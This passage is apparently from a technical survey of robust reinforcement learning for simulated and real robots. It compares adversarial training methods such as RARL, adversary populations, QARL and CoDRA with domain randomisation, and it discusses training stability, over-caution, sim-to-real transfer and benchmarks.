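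They had expected the probabilistic version to suit sudden pushes and the noisy one to suit mass errors, yet the probabilistic version did better on Hopper with changed masses, possibly because the two have similar average effects. An adversary that takes full control for one short step in ten applies the same force, on average, as one that contributes a tenth of every action.

The improvement without disturbances might have come simply from the adversary helping the protagonist explore. Tessler and colleagues tested this by keeping the robust objective but collecting data without the adversary's interference. The noisy version kept its advantage, so exploration does not explain it. The probabilistic version needed both the robust objective and the adversary's actions in the data.

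This improvement depends on the adversary's strength. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) ran the noisy version on three MuJoCo tasks with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$. Under training conditions, the stronger adversary markedly lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the weaker one preserved it. When they changed the mass or other parameters, the stronger adversary improved relative performance in most environments. Relative performance compares a policy with its own return under normal conditions, so it can favour a policy whose normal return is low. A policy that falls from 2,000 to 1,800 keeps 90 per cent of its return, but it still performs worse than one that falls from 4,000 to 2,800 and keeps only 70 per cent.

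### Overfitting to one opponent

Even if the forces allowed to the adversary cover the right modelling errors, training may explore only a small part of what the adversary could do. The protagonist can then overfit to one adversary's behaviour and remain vulnerable to others. Its training return does not reveal this, because a high return can come from a robust protagonist or a predictable adversary.

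Tests that reuse the training adversary have the same weakness. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated robot claw to turn an object while an adversary disturbed its joints. At moderate disturbance strengths, the resulting policy completed the task and an ordinarily trained one failed, but the disturbances came from the same adversary the policy had trained with. The adversarially trained policy also did better under random joint noise, which neither policy had trained against. However, random noise is a milder test, and it did less damage than the adversary in these experiments.

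*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot learning to walk east in a wind from the north or south. If the adversary always produces a north wind in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

Making the adversary random does not necessarily help. Learned policies usually draw each action from a bell-shaped distribution around an average. If the distribution is narrow, the robot can still lean against the average wind. If it is wide, gusts from the two sides largely cancel out. Over 100 steps, independent pushes of 1 newton from either side typically add up to about 10 pushes in one direction, while a steady wind of 1 newton adds up to 100. A single adversary of this kind therefore cannot prepare the robot for a steady wind whose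 direction is unknown at the start.

RARL improves the protagonist only against the current opponent. If the opponent changes from a north wind to a south wind, the protagonist may just lean the other way instead of learning to withstand both. An exact solution to the max-min problem would not have this weakness, because the robust value takes the minimum over every permitted opponent.

### Training against a population

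Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP, trains one protagonist against several adversaries. At the start of each run, the algorithm picks one adversary at random and keeps it for the whole run. With $n$ adversaries, whose policies are $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\mu,P_{\nu_i})$$

The adversaries differ because their networks start from different random values and each learns only from the runs in which it took part. No term in the objective rewards them for differing. If the protagonist learns to lean against a north wind, an adversary that pushes from the south can do more damage, so the population tends to include adversaries that push from both directions.

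The adversaries add their actions to the protagonist's, as in the noisy version of action-robust training, but as a plain sum instead of a weighted average. The protagonist's controls range from $-1$ to 1 and the adversary's from $-0.25$ to 0.25. The simulator limits the two separately, so the protagonist cannot cancel the adversary by always using full control. In the example of the block with the wrong mass, an adversary with these limits could reproduce a doubled mass only when the protagonist uses at most half of its full control.

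To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. Protagonists trained against one adversary had high returns against their own opponent but very low returns against those from other seeds. Protagonists trained against three adversaries did well against nearly all the adversaries they faced. The researchers acknowledge that the three adversaries might have been weaker, so they also tested the policies under changed physics.

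Those tests used three MuJoCo robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. One set varied the torso's mass and the whole environment's friction over a grid. A second set of eight tests gave high friction to some surfaces, such as the floor or a foot, and low friction to the rest. The comparison included both ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and domain randomisation over the grid's ranges of mass and friction. The table gives average returns over ten seeds.

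| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, eight friction tests | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, eight friction tests | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
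| Ant, grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, eight friction tests | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On the grid, training with a single adversary was no better than training without one. In the eight friction tests it helped, nearly doubling the return on Hopper. Populations of adversaries improved on the single adversary by a wide margin on Hopper and a modest one on HalfCheetah. On Ant the differences were tiny, and in the friction tests five adversaries did no better than one. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that populations were more robust in every environment, but most of the evidence for a large effect comes from Hopper.

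In the friction tests on Hopper, the average return rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then tended to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of simulation constant, so each adversary in a larger population had less data to learn from, which may explain the decline.

### Populations and domain randomisation

Domain randomisation had the highest average on Hopper and Ant. In the Hopper friction tests, its average was only slightly above that of the policy trained against three adversaries. That policy scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five tests and about 600 in the other three, while domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. Domain randomisation's lowest score was therefore much higher, and the lowest score is closer than the average to what a max-min method aims to improve.

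HalfCheetah gave the opposite result. Domain randomisation averaged 32 per cent less than ordinary training on the grid, even though it had trained on that range of conditions. Its policy did well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. Optimising an average can sacrifice some conditions to improve others, as Vinitsky and colleagues argue, but this does not fully explain the result, because the ordinary policy had a better average over the same range. The algorithm must also have failed to find a good policy for its own objective, and they accept that optimisation difficulties were partly to blame. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

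Vinitsky and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason to prefer populations, which do not need a range for each physical parameter. But populations still need a limit on the adversary's strength, and the team chose the learning settings using results on the mass and friction grid. An engineer with no idea how mass and friction might vary could not have chosen the settings this way.

### Can a better adversary close the gap?

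Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's single adversary worked better than theirs because Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where it would push. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different learning algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the adversary's design.

Adding adversaries to a population makes training more likely to find the damaging disturbances that they can produce. It does not widen the range of possible disturbances, as a better-designed adversary could, because every member has the same powers. If all the adversaries act through the motors, none can mimic a shifted battery that exerts forces the motors cannot produce. Vinitsky and colleagues note that their mass and friction tests may have been outside what their adversaries could represent, and propose letting future adversaries control the dynamics directly.

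Such an adversary could match many errors exactly. One that sets the block's mass at the start of each run would have the right effect at every level of control, including no effect at zero control. One that sees the previous control and has enough force could imitate a one-step delay. But the designer would first have to know that the mass or the delay might be wrong, and so would need part of the list of possible errors that Pinto and colleagues wanted to avoid.

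Recent evidence is only indirect on whether training against an adversary that imitates a particular modelling error makes a policy robust to that error. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the type of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict which types it handled well. An engineer who uses such an adversary therefore still has to test the policy under the error it imitates.

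## Why does adversarial training become unstable or too cautious?

Adversarial training can fail to reach a good policy even when the adversary has the right powers. The two players' updates may circle the solution or move away from it, so the result depends on when training stops. The adversary may also be so strong that the protagonist learns nothing, or learns a policy that does very little.

### Why the updates may not settle

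Suppose the protagonist chooses a number $x$, the adversary chooses a number $y$, and the protagonist's return is $xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where neither player can gain by changing its own number. Gradient training moves each number a small step in the direction that helps the player who controls it. If both players update at once with step size $\eta$, then

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

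Every update moves the pair further from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by only half a per cent per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it.

RARL's players take turns. If the adversary responds to the new value $x'$ instead of the old one, $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant, so the pair travels around an ellipse about once every 63 steps and never converges to the centre. Longer turns do not help. If both numbers must lie between $-1$ and 1 and each player optimises fully on its turn, the numbers jump between the extremes forever, like the robot that leans north and then south as its opponent changes.

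The average of the points over one circuit is close to the equilibrium, although no single point is. Some methods therefore train each player against an average of its opponent's past behaviour.

The game $xy$ is also an extreme case, because each player's return is linear in its own choice. If each player also receives a small penalty for moving away from zero, $0.05x^2$ for one and $0.05y^2$ for the other, the same simultaneous updates reduce the distance from the origin to 0.7 per cent of its starting value in 1,000 steps.

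### Two ways to destabilise a linear system

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in a setting simple enough for proofs. The state follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ the disturbance. With one state variable, the protagonist's cost at each step is

$$Qx^2+R_u u^2-R_w w^2$$

The objective penalizes the adversary's disturbance, as in H-infinity control. The controller and the adversary both choose actions that are linear functions of the state, $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so training only has to adjust the gains $K$ and $L$. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so sampling noise could not have caused any failure.

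In their main example, each step multiplies the state by $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at each step. At the equilibrium, $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$, each step shrinks the state to 36 per cent of its previous size.

Training can fail even when the starting policy looks safe. With $K=-4.6$ and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. But if the adversary then trains against this fixed $K$, its gain $L$ rises until the system becomes unstable, however small the training steps. The state stops shrinking when $L$ reaches about 2.47. At that point the protagonist's cost still exceeds the adversary's penalty at every time step, so the total has no upper limit and the adversary has no best response.

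To avoid this, the starting policy must satisfy a stricter condition that Zhang and colleagues call robust stability. The policy must stabilise the system by itself, and no disturbance may add more cost than the adversary's penalty for using it. At $K=-4.6$, the most efficient disturbance adds about 1.76 units of cost per unit of penalty, so the policy fails the condition. At $K=-6.6$, it adds about 0.91, so the policy meets the condition.

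Training that starts from a robustly stable controller can still fail if each player trains for too long on its turn. Against $K=-6.6$, the adversary's best response is $L=-2.56$, which it reaches within 100 updates. If $L$ then stays fixed while the protagonist trains, $K$ rises until the system becomes unstable. This happens because the adversary's penalty, which is subtracted from the protagonist's cost, stays at $13.6x^2$ per step whatever the protagonist does. Once $K$ is above about $-3.55$, the penalty exceeds the protagonist's own cost, so the protagonist can improve its objective by letting the state grow.

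Zhang and colleagues address this with a double loop. The inner loop trains the adversary to its best response against the current $K$. The outer loop then moves $K$ by one small step before the adversary trains again. They prove that if the starting policy is robustly stable and the steps are small enough, every later policy is robustly stable too and $K$ converges to its equilibrium value. After $N$ outer steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/N$.

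They also find a suitable start by adjusting a merely stable $K$ until its worst-case ratio of cost to the adversary's penalty falls below one. After they adjusted the start that had failed, even simultaneous updates reached the equilibrium. They have no proof that simultaneous updates converge, and in some other cases a robustly stable start still failed when the adversary made several updates per round.

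### What carries over to neural networks

The guarantee does not carry over to a neural network controlling a walking robot. The proof relies on the fact that every point where both gradients vanish in the linear problem is an equilibrium, and on a condition that an engineer can check with a formula. Neither is available for the neural network, and Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work.

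The failures carry over only partly to RARL. It limits the adversary's force and the length of each run, so the robot falls over instead of producing an infinite cost. RARL also doesn't penalize the adversary for using force, so the protagonist cannot gain reward from the force its adversary uses.

The practical advice applies more widely. It is to start with a protagonist that already withstands some disturbance and change it slowly enough for the adversary to keep up. Pinto and colleagues instead start both players with random parameters. Their experiments show this can work, but the linear study gives no reason to expect it to work on a system that is hard to stabilise.

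### When the adversary is too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong forces bias the runs the protagonist learns from and make learning unstable. A policy-gradient method learns by comparing better runs with worse ones. If only one run in a thousand succeeds, a batch of 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no successes, and the protagonist learns almost nothing about what to do differently.

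The adversary also tends to have the easier task. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. For example, an adversary can knock over a balanced pole with one good push, but the controller has to make a long series of correct responses to keep it upright.

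Excessive caution can occur even when training works perfectly. Suppose a walking robot earns one point per step for staying upright and up to two more for speed, and the adversary can trip it whenever it moves quickly. Standing still may then be the optimal policy, but when there is no adversary, a robot that stands still misses two thirds of the available return. A better training algorithm would only find this policy faster, so fixing the problem requires a weaker adversary or a different objective.

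### A driving study

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested RARL on a simulated car that had to keep its lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values. A run failed if the car left the road. The RARL protagonist started from a partly trained policy.

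In experiments with a zero-sum game, some protagonists became too conservative, and some never recovered from failures early in training. In other cases the adversary always used the maximum disturbance, which made it predictable, and the protagonist overfitted to it.

Ma and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a bonus for keeping each disturbance below its limit, so the game was no longer zero-sum. While the protagonist is weak, a mild disturbance earns the bonus and does nearly as much damage as a strong one. As the protagonist improves, mild disturbances do less damage, and the adversary has more reason to give up the bonus and use stronger ones. They also tried neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

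A new adversary was then trained against each finished policy. RARL's rewards were close to those of the baseline trained without an adversary. The policies trained with the bonus failed less often, and the one that combined the bonus with fictitious self-play never left the road.

The results were worse when the car itself changed. In one test Ma and colleagues limited how fast the steering could turn, as on their real test vehicle, and in another they varied the distance between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe than the baseline and earned less reward. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus improved safety, though it earned slightly less reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that the other methods had converged to poor equilibria. They trained only one network for each of the five methods, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of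 the ranking.

### Making the adversary stronger gradually

Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more skilful. Their method, QARL, adds a reward for randomness to the adversary's objective, weighted by a temperature $\alpha$. The adversary's best policy then chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(b\mid s)\propto e^{-J(s,b)/\alpha}$$

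where $J(s,b)$ is the protagonist's expected return after that action. Suppose one push lowers the return by 10 points and another does no harm. At $\alpha=100$ the adversary picks the harmful push 52 per cent of the time, at $\alpha=10$ it does so 73 per cent of the time, and at $\alpha=2$ more than 99 per cent. Economists call this kind of imperfect choice bounded rationality.

QARL draws the adversary's temperature from a distribution that moves towards zero during training. Each change to this distribution must be small and keep the protagonist's expected return above a threshold set by the designer, so the adversary becomes more skilful only when the protagonist can cope. By the end of training, the adversary is almost fully rational, so QARL makes the original game easier to solve but does not make its solution less cautious.

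Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with three other attempts to improve RARL. Two of them gradually raise the limit on the adversary's force. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises it on a fixed schedule, while Force Curriculum adjusts it to the protagonist's progress using QARL's rule.

The third is the Langevin method of Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), which adds random noise to the gradient updates. The noise moves the parameters among many good policies instead of along one path, with the aim of reaching an equilibrium in which each player mixes several policies. According to a NeurIPS review of *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020), the method tracked equilibria better than ordinary optimisation in simple two-dimensional problems.

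The table adds these methods to the earlier comparison of RARL with SAC. Each figure is an average change relative to SAC.

| Method | Change in performance | Change in robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Langevin | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The robustness tests included no adversary. Performance probably means return against a newly trained adversary, as Reddi and colleagues plot it, although they call it nominal in the text.

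QARL was the only method that improved both measures. Force Curriculum follows nearly the same rule but did much worse, so gradually increasing difficulty is not enough by itself. This is possibly because a random adversary exposes the protagonist to strong pushes from the start, while a weak one does not. As before, the strong forces and the developers' stake in QARL are reasons for caution.

In another experiment, a four-legged robot was trained to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL converged to a poor policy. QARL found a gait that anchors one leg to the ground while the others move, and the robot still reached the goal in winds four times as strong as in training. QARL's success shows that the task was solvable, so RARL's failure came from training.

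Liu and colleagues adjust the adversary's strength continually instead of only raising it. Their method, A2P, uses the noisy version of action-robust training but varies the adversary's weight $\epsilon$, which starts at 0.1. A2P compares the distance between the two players' actions with the recent average distance. In the printed formula, $\epsilon$ rises when the actions are closer than usual and falls when they are further apart. Liu and colleagues partly contradict this formula in their explanation, where they write that the attack should weaken when the actions are close.

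Liu and colleagues tested A2P on four MuJoCo robots with five training runs each. In training, A2P nearly matched SAC without an adversary, while a fixed $\epsilon$ gave lower returns. Across 121 combinations of changed mass and friction, A2P was more robust than both on all four robots. It was also more robust than a version that picked $\epsilon$ at random, so A2P's way of adjusting $\epsilon$ seems to help. Still, the distance between two actions is only a rough measure of harm, because a robot close to falling may topple from a smaller difference than it would withstand when steady.

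### Letting the protagonist commit first

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) models training as a game in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds. The protagonist leads because an engineer chooses a policy before the environment tests it. RARL's ordinary update treats the adversary as fixed, but here the protagonist's update also takes into account how the adversary will respond to the change.

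In the game $xy$, the ordinary gradient for $x$ is $y$. Huang and colleagues instead use $y-x/\lambda$, where the constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The extra term pulls $x$ back towards zero, because a larger $x$ would provoke a more harmful response. With $\lambda=1$ and a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 1 per cent of its starting value in 100 steps.

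For neural networks, the method is guaranteed to converge only locally and under regularity conditions. It also needs second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the parameter count. One of Pinto's HalfCheetah policies, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 parameters and therefore more than 30 million second derivatives. Huang and colleagues report significantly less training instability than with existing methods in robot control and in a highway-merging task with several vehicles.

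### Rewarding the adversary for solvable problems

Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's goal, to stop it from creating environments in which no policy could succeed. Their adversary maximises

$$-\alpha\,R(\pi,P)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(P)$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the protagonist's return in environment $P$, and $V^*(P)$ is the best return that any policy could achieve there. With $\alpha=1$ this is the usual worst case. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the adversary maximises the protagonist's regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the actual one. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses regret in this way.

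Suppose the adversary can choose among three environments.

| Environment | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Easy | 100 | 95 | 5 |

A worst-case adversary picks the impossible environment, where the protagonist has nothing to learn, while an adversary that maximises regret picks the hard one, where the protagonist could gain 50 points. In this example, any $\alpha$ between about 0.24 and 0.73 leads to the hard environment. Once the protagonist masters it, the regret there disappears and the adversary has to find another weakness.

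Minimizing the largest regret does not guarantee the highest worst-case return, which was the reason for worst-case planning. Suppose the best possible returns in two environments are 100 and 20. One policy scores 50 and 20, and another scores 95 and 10. The largest regret is 50 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second policy, even though its worst return is half as high. This choice may be sensible for a delivery robot, but not if a return of 10 means that the robot has injured someone.

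The best possible return is unknown, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training another policy in the same environments. If that policy is poor, a solvable environment can look impossible, and the adversary gets no reward for choosing it.

### Cost per unit of disturbance

Lee and Lee keep the adversary in check with a ratio. Let $J_1$ be the accumulated cost and $J_2$ the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, both discounted. In their method, CoDRA, the protagonist minimises and the adversary maximises

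$$J=\frac{J_1}{J_2}$$

A large disturbance is worthwhile for the adversary only if it causes a great deal of damage for its size. Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, which leaves each player's best choice unchanged but makes the gradients easier to compute. If $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the adversary's parameters, its update follows

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

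so the adversary gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance does.

An ordinary disturbance penalty, as in H-infinity control, gives the adversary the objective $J_1-g^2J_2$, where $J_1$ is the cost, $J_2$ is the squared disturbance, and the designer sets the weight $g^2$. Multiplying CoDRA's update by $J_1$ shows that it also penalizes disturbance, but with a weight equal to the current ratio $J_1/J_2$. If the cost is 30 and the squared disturbance is 10, the weight is 3, so one more unit of squared disturbance has to add at least 3 to the cost to benefit the adversary. If the protagonist improves and the cost falls to 5 while the squared disturbance stays at 10, the weight falls to 0.5. A fixed weight of 2 might make the adversary stop disturbing the system at that stage.

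The protagonist's update also differs from RARL's, but for a given adversary only the step size changes. The controller affects $J_2$ only through the states that the system visits, and Lee and Lee ignore this effect. The protagonist therefore has no incentive to make the adversary exert more effort, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' second example that incentive destabilised training.

In practice, one neural network estimates the future cost and another estimates the future squared disturbance. CoDRA divides each estimate by one plus the absolute value of its average over the current batch of data, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients. Lee and Lee call this a self-normalised update. Adding one avoids division by numbers close to zero.

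Adding one to both parts of the ratio can also change the adversary's best strategy. Suppose the cost is $1+3J_2$, where the 1 is the cost without any disturbance. The plain ratio is $3+1/J_2$, which is largest when the disturbance is almost zero, so an adversary that maximised it exactly would barely disturb the system. After adding one to both parts, the ratio becomes $(2+3J_2)/(1+J_2)$, which rises as the disturbance grows. H-infinity control avoids this problem because the system starts at rest and has zero cost until something disturbs it.

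Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart with a single pendulum and on a harder task with two linked pendulums, where an episode ends with a penalty if the tip falls too low. They compared it with six other methods, including RARL, domain randomisation, Tessler's two action-robust methods and training with random pushes. They trained each method 20 times on each task. The tests used constant forces and altered masses, with no adversary. The table gives average costs on the double pendulum, so lower is better.

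| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass settings | 0.89 | 1.28 (random pushes) |
| Lower link half as heavy, upper link twice as heavy | 6.17 | 1.65 (probabilistic action-robust) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of episodes with CoDRA and in 54 to 100 per cent with the main comparison methods. The advantage was marginal at a force of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5. CoDRA's lower average over the mass settings could be due to chance, but it did significantly worse than the probabilistic method when the lower link was light and the upper one heavy.

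On the single pendulum, CoDRA was not the best method in any of the main tests. Its average cost was 1.91 without a force and 34.1 under a force of 6, compared with 0.59 and 28.5 for RARL. Results varied so much between training runs that neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most harm to training, as on the double pendulum.

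Part of CoDRA's gain on the double pendulum may come from learning the basic task better rather than from robustness. Even with no force and the original masses, ordinary training had about 30 times CoDRA's cost, so it had not learned that task well. The comparison with RARL changes the update schedule as well as the objective. CoDRA updates both players throughout each episode, while Lee and Lee's version of RARL trains them in alternating blocks of ten episodes. Testing RARL with CoDRA's schedule would show how much of the improvement comes from the ratio. Lee and Lee acknowledge that CoDRA has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because its ratio describes one learned adversary, not the worst possible disturbance.

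## Do robust policies transfer to new simulators and real robots?

Most of the tests described so far changed a few settings, such as mass or friction, in the simulator used to train the policy. These tests are easy to run, and the engineer knows exactly what changed. But the rest of the simulator stays the same, including any errors in how it models contact, motors or the passage of time, so a policy that relies on those errors can still pass. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) note in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that learned policies tend to exploit a simulator's quirks in ways that are impossible in the real world.

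Moving the policy to a second simulator is a stricter test, because it changes the equations as well as the numbers in them. Suppose two programs simulate the same weight bouncing on the same frictionless spring about 1.6 times a second, in steps of 0.002 seconds. One computes each new position and velocity from the old ones, which makes the bounce grow to 2.7 times its original size in ten seconds, although it should stay constant. The other updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to move the weight, which keeps the size of the bounce almost constant. The second program could reproduce the growth only with slightly negative friction, which no engineer would list as a plausible value.

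Running a policy on a physical robot exposes it to every modelling error at once, including those nobody has thought of. But trials on hardware are slow and few, and the cause of a failure is not apparent from the failure itself. A policy that succeeds in all ten trials could still have a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

Researchers do not always distinguish these kinds of evidence. Peng and colleagues say that earlier methods, apparently including those of Pinto and Rajeswaran, had shown transfer only "between different simulators". But those two teams had changed the settings of a single physics engine, so their results are the weakest kind of evidence.

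### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation replaces the adversary with a random draw. The designer chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over a list of physical parameters $\xi$, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[R(\pi,P_\xi)\bigr]$$

Before each episode, the algorithm draws new simulator parameters. It then runs the policy and updates it with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. There is no adversary to train, so training cannot cycle as it can in RARL, where the policy and adversary keep adapting to each other. But the designer has to list the parameters that may be wrong and give each one a range.

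Antonova and colleagues had already used random friction and delay to train a two-armed Baxter robot to pivot an object in its gripper. Peng and colleagues applied the method to a Fetch arm with seven joints, which had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. The policy lost a point for every time step on which the puck was more than 7 cm from the target. They randomised 95 parameters, including these:

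| Quantity | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Mass of each part of the arm | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |
| Strength of the joint controller's response | 0.5 to 2 times the default |
| Average extra time between actions | 1 to 8 milliseconds |

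The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. If the simulator drew the mass multiplier uniformly between 0.25 and 4, the arm would be heavier than its default in 80 per cent of draws. Peng and colleagues instead drew masses, damping and friction on a logarithmic scale, so a part was as likely to have half its default mass as double.

The simulator kept most parameters fixed throughout each episode, but it changed the timing of the actions at every step and added random errors to the sensor readings.

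The best push depends on the puck's friction, which the robot cannot measure directly. Peng and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory of earlier states and actions, using a recurrent neural network called an LSTM. If the puck slides further than expected after one push, the policy can push more gently the next time. A second network, needed only during training, estimated future reward and also received the simulator's true parameters as input.

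Training used about 100 million time steps, which took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. The same number of steps on the real arm would take about 46 days without a pause.

### Results on the real arm

Peng and colleagues trained four kinds of policy in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training. They had done little to match the simulator to the arm, and the same commands moved the simulated and real joints along visibly different paths.

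| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, LSTM memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomisation clearly helped, even with so few trials. Without memory, the randomised policy succeeded in eight of 12 trials and the ordinary one in none of ten. It is less certain that memory helped on the real arm. The randomised policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, but its advantage over the one without memory could still be due to chance.

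Simulated tests, the weakest kind of evidence, can mislead. The ordinary policy succeeded in about half of the simulated episodes with random physics, which suggests moderate robustness, but it failed every time on the arm. The policy with an LSTM and the one given eight past steps had similar success rates in simulation, 91 and 87 per cent, but differed more on hardware.

In another test, the team stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which lowered its friction and made its contact with the table less regular. The LSTM policy succeeded 91 per cent of the time, about as often as without the packet. The simulated training included no such packet, so the policy was robust to some changes beyond the randomised parameters.

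### The cost of wide ranges

A wide training range is more likely to cover the real robot, but it can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose a wheeled robot detects the edge of a platform 1 metre ahead and must choose its speed without knowing how well its wheels grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, it can stop in time from any speed up to 3.1 metres per second. Its return is its speed if it stops, and $-10$ if it falls.

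If training draws the friction uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best speed is 2.8 metres per second and the robot never falls. If the range widens to 0 to 1, with the same average, the best speed drops to about 0.87. The robot still falls in about 4 per cent of the draws, and on a floor with friction 0.5 it moves at less than a third of the speed it could safely use. A worst-case planner would do even worse with the wide range, because its adversary would choose zero friction and the robot would never move.

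Memory can reduce this loss of performance. A robot that first brakes gently can estimate the friction from how quickly it slows, then speed up if the grip is good. A learning policy has the same advantage against Iyengar's static adversary when the true kernel is milder than the worst case. The advantage depends on the parameter staying fixed long enough to be worth learning.

Wide randomisation ranges can also make training harder. In Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, domain randomisation went from the least robust method on HalfCheetah to the most robust after a change in the friction range. An engineer therefore needs some knowledge of the real system to choose a range, even though the method is attractive because it does not require an accurate model.

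### Benchmarks

Each of these studies used its own task and disturbances, but three software packages now let researchers test many methods under common conditions. One is Zouitine and colleagues' RRLS, introduced earlier, which focuses on changed physics in MuJoCo. Another is *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 60 tasks, including robot arms, humanoids and teams of robots. It can alter the policy's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The changes can be random or come from an adversary, and one option has a large language model choose them from the current state and reward. Gu, Shi and colleagues found that existing algorithms often fell short on challenging tasks even when only one of these four elements changed.

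*RobustRLlib*, the 2026 package by Chen and colleagues, contains more algorithms and adds delay. By their count, the three compare as follows.

| Package | Robust algorithms tested | Coverage of observations, actions, transitions and rewards | Delay | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | 4 | 2 of 4 | No | Partly |
| Robust Gymnasium | 4 | 4 of 4 | No | Yes |
| RobustRLlib | 17 | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes |

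The main comparison in *RobustRLlib* covers 14 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones in 220 of its 273 settings. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per task and tested each policy for 20 episodes per setting. They rescaled the returns on every task so that 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 that of a strong one. On Hopper, one point on this scale is about 33 units of raw return.

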